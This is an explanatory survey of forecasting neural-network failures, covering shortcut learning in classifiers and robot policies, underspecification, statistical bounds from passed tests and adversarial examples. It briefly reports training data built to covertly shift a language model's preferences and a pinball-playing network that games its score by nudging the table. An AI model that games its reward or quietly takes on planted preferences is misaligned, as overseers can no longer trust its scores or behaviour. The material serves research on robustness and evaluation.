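# Predicting failure modes of neural classifiers and control policies from their training data

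## What does predicting a failure from training data mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by fitting them to examples, and nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Developers therefore tend to learn where a network fails by observing its failures. Failure prediction is the attempt to work out beforehand, from the examples and the way training uses them, in which situations the network will fail.

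In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) further trained π0, a network that controls robot arms, on two sets of recordings. In one set, the camera was at position A and the arm carried out one instruction. In the other, the camera was at position B and the arm carried out a different instruction. When the researchers gave the second instruction with the camera at position A, the arm did the first task. The recordings alone gave reason to suspect this failure, because the camera position in them identified the task as well as the instruction did.

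The network in this experiment is a policy, which maps what a robot observes (here camera images and a written instruction) to the robot's next action. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. In both cases the output depends on features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the colour of a patch, the outline of a cup or the camera's angle to the table.

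Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, the procedure looks for a network f that makes the average loss L small:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The gradient of this average loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many times. A policy can learn the same way from demonstrations, which record the robot's observation and action at each moment of a task. The recorded actions serve as the right answers, and roboticists call this method behaviour cloning.

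*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk. Developers use it in place of the expected loss over the whole population of inputs, which nobody can compute. They check this substitution by splitting their data at random, training the network on one part (the training set), and scoring it on the other (the test set). This check is limited because a random split carries the quirks of the data collection into both parts.

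In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on the toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but performed at chance when the positions varied, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about the shapes themselves. Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. The change in arrangement was a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which the network is used.

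Robot tests can miss a shortcut just as easily. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never received the instruction succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, averaged over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that did receive it. A policy's score on these tasks is therefore almost useless for judging whether it follows instructions.

A failure mode is a describable kind of situation in which a system fails repeatedly, so a single misread photograph does not count as one. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars that was trained partly on images from a game engine, which drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector worked on rendered test images but failed badly in a real car. Its failure mode was real roadsides.

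### How much a prediction can claim

A forecaster can predict the kind of situation in which a model will fail, how often it will fail, or whether it will fail on a particular input. For example, a forecaster might predict that a robot arm will do the wrong task whenever the camera and the instruction come in a pairing absent from the demonstrations. The forecaster might instead predict that the arm will do so in half of such attempts, or that it will do so in one particular attempt, with a cup and a lamp in specific positions. A developer can use the kind of situation to decide which data to collect, while the rate bears on whether to deploy the arm at all. An operator can use a forecast for a single input to decide when to take over.

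Correct predictions for every input in a set also give the failure rate, but a correct failure rate doesn't identify which inputs will fail. For a robot policy facing changes in lighting, distracting objects or object locations, *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) sets two separate problems, ranking the changes by how much they hurt performance and predicting the policy's actual performance under each. Ranking is the weaker form of prediction, because a ranking can be perfect even when every predicted success rate is off by thirty percentage points.

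The weakest claim is that a failure is possible, and much of what people can prove from data is of this kind. Xing and colleagues divide the factors behind an observation into those relevant to the task, r, and those irrelevant to it, s. A shortcut becomes available when r and s depend on each other in the training data, that is, when p(r, s) ≠ p(r)p(s). The network has taken the shortcut only if its output varies with s. Anyone who can measure the factors can check for the dependence before training, but whether the output varies with s is a property of the trained network.

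*APT* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models (policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions), contains an unusually clear argument from the data alone. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action, and let H stand for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing once others are known. Suppose the image nearly gives the instruction away, so that H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε. Then

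H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

Both sides of the first equality measure the information that the action and instruction share once the image is known. The left-hand side is also how much the lowest loss a policy can reach falls when the policy is given the instruction. So a policy can come within ε of the best possible loss without ever using the instruction.

That proves that the network can ignore the instruction with almost no increase in training loss, but not that it will. To predict that it will, *APT* also assumes that gradient descent tends towards the simpler solution and that the vision-only policy is the simpler one. Both assumptions are plausible, but the forecast can go wrong if either is false. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes two opposite patterns in current policies. Some carry out a familiar task from the scene even when the instruction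 is missing or changed. In others, the instruction triggers a familiar trajectory or location, and vision only adjusts how the arm carries it out. A correlation between scene and instruction is compatible with either pattern, so a forecaster also has to predict which one will occur. Models also differ in how far a shortcut persists through their layers. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), task-related visual features pulled the internal representation of the action towards the shortcut in early layers, and later layers brought it back into line with the instruction in only some models.

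### Four sources of evidence

Training data alone can be enough to predict a failure. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, a start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected the healthy samples from university students. The company was warned that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but for the wrong reasons, because the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. The warning was about a kind of failure, with no estimate of its rate, and it didn't require a network.

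Larger datasets make this harder. Xing and colleagues used only the images and instructions in a large robot dataset to compute how varied each part is and how far apart the parts are. They concede that these measurements do not identify which correlations a policy trained on the whole dataset exploits.

Training data alone does not determine how a network will fail. In the star-and-moon example, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken the position shortcut, so the same data would have led to a different result. More generally, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set and still compute their answers in different ways, which is called underspecification. A forecaster working from data must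 therefore also know, or assume, something about the network and the training procedure.

A second source is the data together with the trained model. Data attribution uses both to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if developers removed or reweighted given training examples. *MAGIC* (2025) treats this as predicting how a model would behave after training on a different dataset, without running that training. The methods in *Predictive Red Teaming* also start from a finished policy, along with observations from ordinary conditions, and predict how the policy will perform in altered conditions before anyone tests the robot in them.

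The third source is labelled errors. Someone runs the network on inputs with known answers, marks the mistakes and looks for what they have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates this search and describes each group of errors in words. It produced the group's exact name in 35% of its test settings. How finely to divide the errors into groups is partly a choice. For example, *CB-SLICE* (2026) discusses a broad group of errors on blond men that may contain separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks.

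A trial run, or rollout, is one complete run of a policy in a simulator or on a real robot. Rollouts let researchers see errors that build up as each action changes the next observation, but they take a lot of work. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) annotated 3,180 of them for *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*.

In the strict sense, predicting a failure from training data means using only information that exists before the training run in question. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task this way for language models. An estimator receives the training set and the base model, which has not yet been trained on that set, and outputs the probability of an unintended behaviour after training. Forecasts from a trained model are predictions in a looser sense, because training is over but the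 failure has not yet appeared. Labelled errors and trial runs show failures that have already occurred, so they support prediction only to the extent that the same kind of failure recurs on new inputs.

### Explaining a failure, detecting it, predicting it

Large datasets contain many accidental correlations, so after a failure an investigator can usually find one that fits. The fit alone is weak evidence that the correlation caused the failure. Philosophers of science have argued over a general version of this point since the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person sees 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 flips before the first one and gets the first 99 right. Both predict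 heads for the hundredth flip, but nearly everyone trusts the second person more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction was imaginary. He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has independent grounds, that these grounds are what make it credible, and that a lucky guess gains no credibility from having come first. Someone forecasting network failures can accept this and still insist on naming the failure in advance, because that is the easiest way to show that the grounds for the forecast did not come from the failure itself. The information the forecaster used matters more than the timing, so a researcher who forecasts the result of a finished experiment without having seen it is still predicting.

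Explaining a failure after it happens is also useful. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, traces a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them, so that developers can repair the dataset. The dissertation treats detection as a separate problem, in which a detector takes the observations and actions so far in a run and outputs "ok" or "failure" as early in the run as possible.

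Many papers on detection call it prediction. Podolinsky and colleagues use "predicting a failure" to mean raising an alarm during a run, no later than when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use it to mean ranking a classifier's correct outputs above its wrong ones. Both methods work on an input that the network has already received, which someone forecasting from training data doesn't have.

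A forecast can be right by luck, as Keynes's guess was, so it must also beat a simple baseline. For classifiers, the usual baseline is the network's own confidence, which is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that none of the prevalent methods outperformed this baseline across a range of realistic sources of failure. Shin and Kim have since done somewhat better by combining confidence with a measure of how typical an image's internal features are for its predicted class. The combination matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift. For predicting a robot's failure mode, the baseline can be to always give the most common modes. Podolinsky and colleagues report gains of up to 44% over this baseline on unseen tasks, counting a forecast as right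 if the true mode was among its top three.

For strict prediction the natural baseline is that training changes nothing. Wang and colleagues did not score their method that way, but their figures allow it. They took training data that seemed to have nothing to do with pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the UK, yet was designed to shift a model's preferences towards them. To forecast the shift, they averaged the base model's internal activations over the data, added a scaled copy of that average to its activations on test questions, and counted how often the answers named the target. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, in percent of answers:

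| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

The forecast beats "no change" for three of the four targets. It gets the direction right for Reagan but the rate badly wrong, and it gets the direction wrong for New York. A keyword search and a language model's reading of the data both forecast zero for every target, and injecting random features in place of the data's average gave forecasts between 0.2% and 1.7%. These baselines are easy to beat, except on New York, where the true rate also fell close to zero. Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. If "best" means closest to what training later produced, they used the outcome to choose the forecast, and the table overstates the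 method's accuracy.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test with people. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 training sets for language models and had to pick out a behaviour that each set would induce. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86% on the same sets. The datasets came from an automated search for side effects that readers would not expect, so the 63% probably understates how well researchers would do on ordinary data.

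Machine forecasts are also less accurate on harder questions. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model towards one tendency would affect its other tendencies, without access to the results. Its best forecasts correlated with the outcomes at only about 0.35. Fine-tuning a different model and measuring the effects there predicted the outcomes better.

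## What does a passed test show?

Suppose a network gets every one of n test inputs right. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A network with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the rate. With no failures in 300 trials the bound is 1%, and with none in 10,000 it is 0.03%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

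The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular network fails less often than 3/n. That probability also depends on how good the network was likely to be before the test. The bound requires no assumptions about how the network works, but the trials must be independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one video amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent trials. The developers must also have settled on the network before they saw the results.

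Such tests take a long time when failures are rare. The research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive, and Smith (2018) quoted the result in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a system safety mailing list. A fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

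### When the conditions change

A failure rate is an average over situations. If situation k makes up a share wₖ of the inputs, and the network fails on a share pₖ of those, then

failure rate = Σ wₖ pₖ

A test bounds the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the test. If a network fails whenever the sun is low, and one image in 10,000 shows a low sun, a test of 300 images will include no such image 97% of the time, so the network could easily get a perfect score. That score would bound the failure rate at 1%. But on an evening drive, half the images might show a low sun, and the failure rate would then be at least 50%.

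The bound also doesn't depend on which features the network uses. The classifier that told stars from moons by their position could have passed 10,000 trials as easily as 300, as long as the shapes stayed in their usual corners.

### Networks that a test cannot tell apart

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the whole training procedure as underspecified because it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Developers often treat these networks as interchangeable.

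In one of their cases, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On the standard ImageNet test they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. On pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, average accuracy was 25.9%.

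The low average accuracy on ObjectNet is a weakness of the training procedure as a whole, so someone who knew the data and the architecture might have predicted it. The spread on pixelated images comes from the seed, so a forecaster who knows everything else can at best predict the average, and will typically miss an individual copy's accuracy by about two points. That error is small compared with the 50-point gap between the ImageNet and ObjectNet averages. But changing the seed is about the smallest change a developer can make, and other choices can matter much more.

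### Two shortcuts that survived testing

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as "horse".

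To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers divided its output among the pixels of the image. For the neural network, the largest shares fell on the horse and its rider. For the Fisher-vector model, they fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source. Such maps are only suggestive, so the researchers also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher-vector model's decision and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". The standard test had not revealed this reliance on the tag because its horse pictures carried the tags too.

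The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges, and on pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed markedly when the researchers padded the images differently. They missed the shortcut when they inspected the maps by hand, and found it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity. A forecaster looking through the original photographs would also have missed it, because the padding was not in them.

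Policies can also pass for the wrong reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played Atari Pinball better than human players. It had learned to ignore the flippers and nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few nudges.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest radiographs from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, and tested it on new patients from both. They measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on the new patients from the two systems combined,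 but only 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

The same network reached an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when scored on each hospital system separately. The pooled figure can be higher than both because it also compares patients across hospitals. Knowing where an image came from helps with those comparisons, since pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images from these two systems. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most other regions were also enough on their own to identify the hospital.

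A network can recognise the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia classifier did so. Zech and colleagues therefore built five datasets, each with 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every dataset 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems varied. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it first on held-out patients with the same split, then on the Indiana images.

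| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The five networks rank in exactly the reverse order in Indiana as on the internal tests. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The gap between internal and Indiana performance is firmer evidence, because it was statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets and nearly absent for the balanced one.

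Anyone who had tabulated diagnoses by hospital before training could have predicted this kind of failure. The table would not have shown the size of the drop, and the researchers could not establish how else the hospitals differed. For example, Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and its labels counted a case as positive even when a radiologist only raised the possibility.

A test at an outside hospital exposes a shortcut like this one, but some shortcuts work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that learns to spot the tube could do well wherever researchers test it on ordinary hospital records. In an emergency department, it could miss a collapsed lung in patients who have not yet been treated.

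### Can evaluation alone give assurance?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The training data do not single out one network, because many settings of the weights reach an equally low loss.
2. Some of these settings solve the task in different ways and behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.
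3. The differences in behaviour come from differences in the networks' internal algorithms and representations.
4. People will use the networks in conditions unlike those of training and testing.
5. So good scores do not settle how a network will behave in use, and anyone who wants assurance must also study its internal structure.

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 support the first two premises, and the hospitals illustrate the fourth. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the third as a position and concede that the link between internal structure and behaviour on new inputs still needs a mathematical account. The premise has to be true in a weak sense, since two networks that answer the same input differently must compute something different. But the recommendation to study internal structure also requires that researchers be able to find the difference and use it to predict the network's behaviour.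 The negative half of the conclusion, that good scores are not enough, follows without the third premise.

Machine learning has come this far with almost no theory of this kind, so trial and error may continue to be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer this objection with the history of steam engines. Engineers built them by tinkering, but people died in accidents as pressures and temperatures rose, and making the engines safe took a better understanding of thermodynamics. The analogy gives some reason to expect failures outside familiar conditions, but it doesn't show that broader testing would miss them.

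Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make the case for broader testing precise by replacing the single test with a large population of requirements. Each requirement has its own loss, input distribution and limit on the average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary traffic and another collisions in hazardous situations. A car that fails the collision requirement then can't make up for it by driving better on wide, empty roads, however rare the hazards are in everyday driving.

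The tester draws n requirements at random, draws k fresh examples for each, and accepts the network only if its average loss on the examples stays within the threshold every time. Let γ be the margin by which a violation must exceed the threshold to count, ε the share of such violations that the tester will tolerate, and δ the accepted chance of passing a network that exceeds this share. It is enough to take, rounding up,

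k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the test needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all. This is the 3/n bound applied to requirements instead of single trials. With single trials, 300 passes would give the same 1% bound. The test needs twice as many requirements because 35 examples are only guaranteed to expose a violated requirement half the time.

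The proof assumes that the developers fixed the network before the test, that the tester drew the requirements independently from a chosen distribution, that the examples are fresh and independent, and that every loss lies between 0 and 1. If the developers use the results to alter the network or choose between networks, they need new tests or a new analysis. The proof assumes nothing about how the network computes its answers, so underspecification does not weaken the guarantee.

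The guarantee covers only the population of requirements someone has chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a population that captures what people want, and they warn that a large collection of near-duplicate requirements may miss important parts of the task. For the pneumonia classifier, a requirement could be an acceptable error rate on pneumonia patients at one hospital. A tester would then need 600 randomly drawn hospitals, with 35 such patients from each, but Zech and colleagues had only three hospital systems. For the collapsed-lung classifier, testing at 600 hospitals would not help unless someone thought to include patients without chest tubes.

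So broader testing can give assurance where testers can sample the conditions of use, regardless of how the network works internally. The argument by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is stronger for conditions that nobody can sample yet or has thought to include. Random sampling is also a poor way to find inputs deliberately constructed to cause an error, such as adversarial examples, which differ only slightly from inputs the network gets right.

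## What do adversarial examples reveal about a classifier?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search for one as an optimisation problem. Let f be a classifier and x an image, stored as m pixel values between 0 and 1. Pick a wrong class l and look for the change r that solves

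minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute, but a search guided by the gradient finds good approximations. For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a change that was hard to see but made the network misclassify the image. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%.

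A faster construction limits the change to at most ε per pixel and looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss L the most. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i, a small change raises the loss by about Σ δᵢgᵢ. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows, which gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Unlike training, this attack holds the weights fixed and takes a single gradient step on the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

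### Many weak features

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the attack works because many tiny changes add up. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a model that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each input have 2,500 independent features, each with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of the average of all 2,500 features.

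The average of the 2,500 features has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√2500 = 0.02, so its mean is five standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. An attacker moves every feature by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation, against the label. For comparison, a random perturbation moves every feature by 0.2 in a direction chosen by coin flip.

| Change to each feature | Mean of the average, times y | Standard deviation | Wrong answers |
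| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.2, random direction | 0.1 | 0.0204 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 0.2, against the label | −0.1 | 0.02 | all but 1 in 3.5 million |

The attacker's changes all push the same way, so they move the sum of the features by 2,500 × 0.2 = 500. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by only √2,500 × 0.2 = 10.

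More data would not improve this classifier, because averaging is already the best use of these features, and a network that ignored them would lose accuracy. The task also includes one sturdier feature, which is +1 or −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate, and shifts of 0.2 don't change its predictions. But Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this task must rely on the weak features so heavily that the attack can cut its accuracy to 19% or less.

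Deep networks are not linear, so the example shows one way they might fail but doesn't prove that they do fail this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks are considerably less linear in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions, which is evidence against the simplest form of the linear explanation.

### Why random noise misses the weakness

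In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a group of mathematicians including Desmond Higham proved a general version of the gap between random and chosen changes. Suppose an input has m features and lies a distance d from the boundary where the classifier's answer switches, and that the boundary is flat nearby. Draw a random change evenly from a ball of radius R around the input, with R at least d. The chance that it switches the answer is at most

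½ (1 − d²/R²)^(m/2)

which shrinks exponentially as m grows. In the averaging example, a typical input is 5 units from the boundary, because moving all 2,500 features by 0.1 covers a distance of 0.1 × 50. The attacker's shift of 0.2 has length 10. For random changes of up to that length, the bound is ½ × 0.75¹²⁵⁰, or less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁶.

Real networks behave in a similar way. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the median pair, the networks were 95.8% accurate on test images, and a small attack succeeded on about 90% of the images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to twice the length of the smallest attack they had found. At least one of these changes switched the network's answer for only 0.17% of the images. That share rose to 2.57% at up to five times the length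 and 40.57% at ten times. On the much larger images of ImageNet, where theory predicts a wider gap, random changes up to ten times as long as the attack switched one standard network's answer for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

If a classifier makes no errors in 2,000 trials that each add random noise to the same image, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on its failure rate around that image. This bound applies only to random noise of the size tested.

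Random noise is also a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues added it to the training images, the error rate on attacked digits stayed at 86% to 90%. Training on the attacked digits themselves reduced it to 17.9%. This is adversarial training, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. Instead of the average loss, the procedure minimises the average worst-case loss:

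minimise (1/n) Σ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where each maximum is over all δ within the limit

At each stage of training, the procedure attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum loss by taking many small gradient steps and bringing the change to the image back within the limit after each one. Their 2017 network classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, a record at the time.

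### Useful features that people cannot see

In the averaging example, the weak features really do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the same is true of photographs. They define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, and E for the average over the data:

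- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is γ-robustly useful if E[min y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all permitted changes δ.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

The scaled average of the 2,500 features has a usefulness of about 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. An attack changes this to −0.98, so the average is about as useful and as non-robust as a feature can be. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes to the input the definition allows, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes that people barely notice.

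To find out whether photographs contain such features, the researchers built training sets in which almost nothing else could help a network predict the labels. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then chose a target class for each training image. They altered the image until the network assigned it to that class, limiting the change to a Euclidean length of 0.5, or roughly two brightness steps out of 255 for each pixel value. They then labeled the altered image with the target class. To a person, the result looks like, for example, an unaltered photograph of a dog labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

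The experiment used both random and fixed targets. With random targets, each image's label was chosen at random, so its visible content is almost useless for predicting that label. With fixed targets, every image took the label of the class after its own in the list. The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on that relationship would get every ordinary test image wrong.

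| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups of very uneven size, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. But neither altered training set would teach a network to always answer "dog", because the random targets are equally likely to be any group and the fixed targets give dog images a different label.

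The pattern that made the first network output "cat" also occurs in real photographs of cats. The new network had to learn "cat" mainly from this pattern, yet it recognised them. It would have had no way to do so if the pattern were an accident of the first network's weights, because the pattern would then be absent from real photographs.

A control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with changes computed from an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed targets. Since 25.2% is still above chance, some recognisable content may have leaked into the random-target images. Leakage is a much weaker explanation for the fixed-target result, because the original content in those images is far stronger and indicates the wrong class.

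Other groups have obtained similar results. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports above-chance accuracy for the random-target version on all five sets of medical images tested, including 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%.

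### What follows, and what doesn't

Test accuracy therefore does not identify the features a network uses. The clearest evidence comes from another pair of training sets that Ilyas and colleagues built. For each training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until a chosen network represented it internally in almost the same way as the original image, then gave it the original's label. A new network trained on these photographs scored 87.7% on the standard test when the chosen network was an ordinary one and 85.4% when it was adversarially trained. Under attacks of length 0.25, the two new networks' accuracies differed far more, at 0.8% and 48.2% respectively.

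This is also a problem for anyone who predicts failures by inspecting the training data. Someone who inspected the mislabelled photographs would have expected a network trained on them to do no better than chance if the target labels were random, and to get nearly everything wrong if they were fixed.

But a forecaster who trains a stand-in network on the data can make adversarial examples for it and predict that some of them will also fool a network nobody has trained yet. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one small digit network and gave them to another with different layer sizes, which got 20.3% of them wrong. When the networks swapped roles, the error rate was 6.6%. Neither network made errors under random noise of greater size. Adversarial examples also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Shared non-robust features would explain this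 transfer. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, those that scored higher on ordinary photographs also tended to be fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

A forecast of how a classifier will fail on adversarial examples applies to inputs that someone has altered on purpose. It doesn't predict the failure rate in ordinary use, where a harmful combination of thousands of tiny changes almost never arises by chance.

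The experiments don't show that every error comes from non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues constructed changes that fooled one network but not copies of it trained from other random seeds. Networks trained on these images scored only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, so the changes carried almost no information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They also didn't trace their ordinary network's errors on unaltered test photographs, 4.7% of the total, to non-robust features. Some shortcuts are robust, such as the source tag on the horse pictures, which was legible and would hardly have been hidden by slight changes to each pixel.

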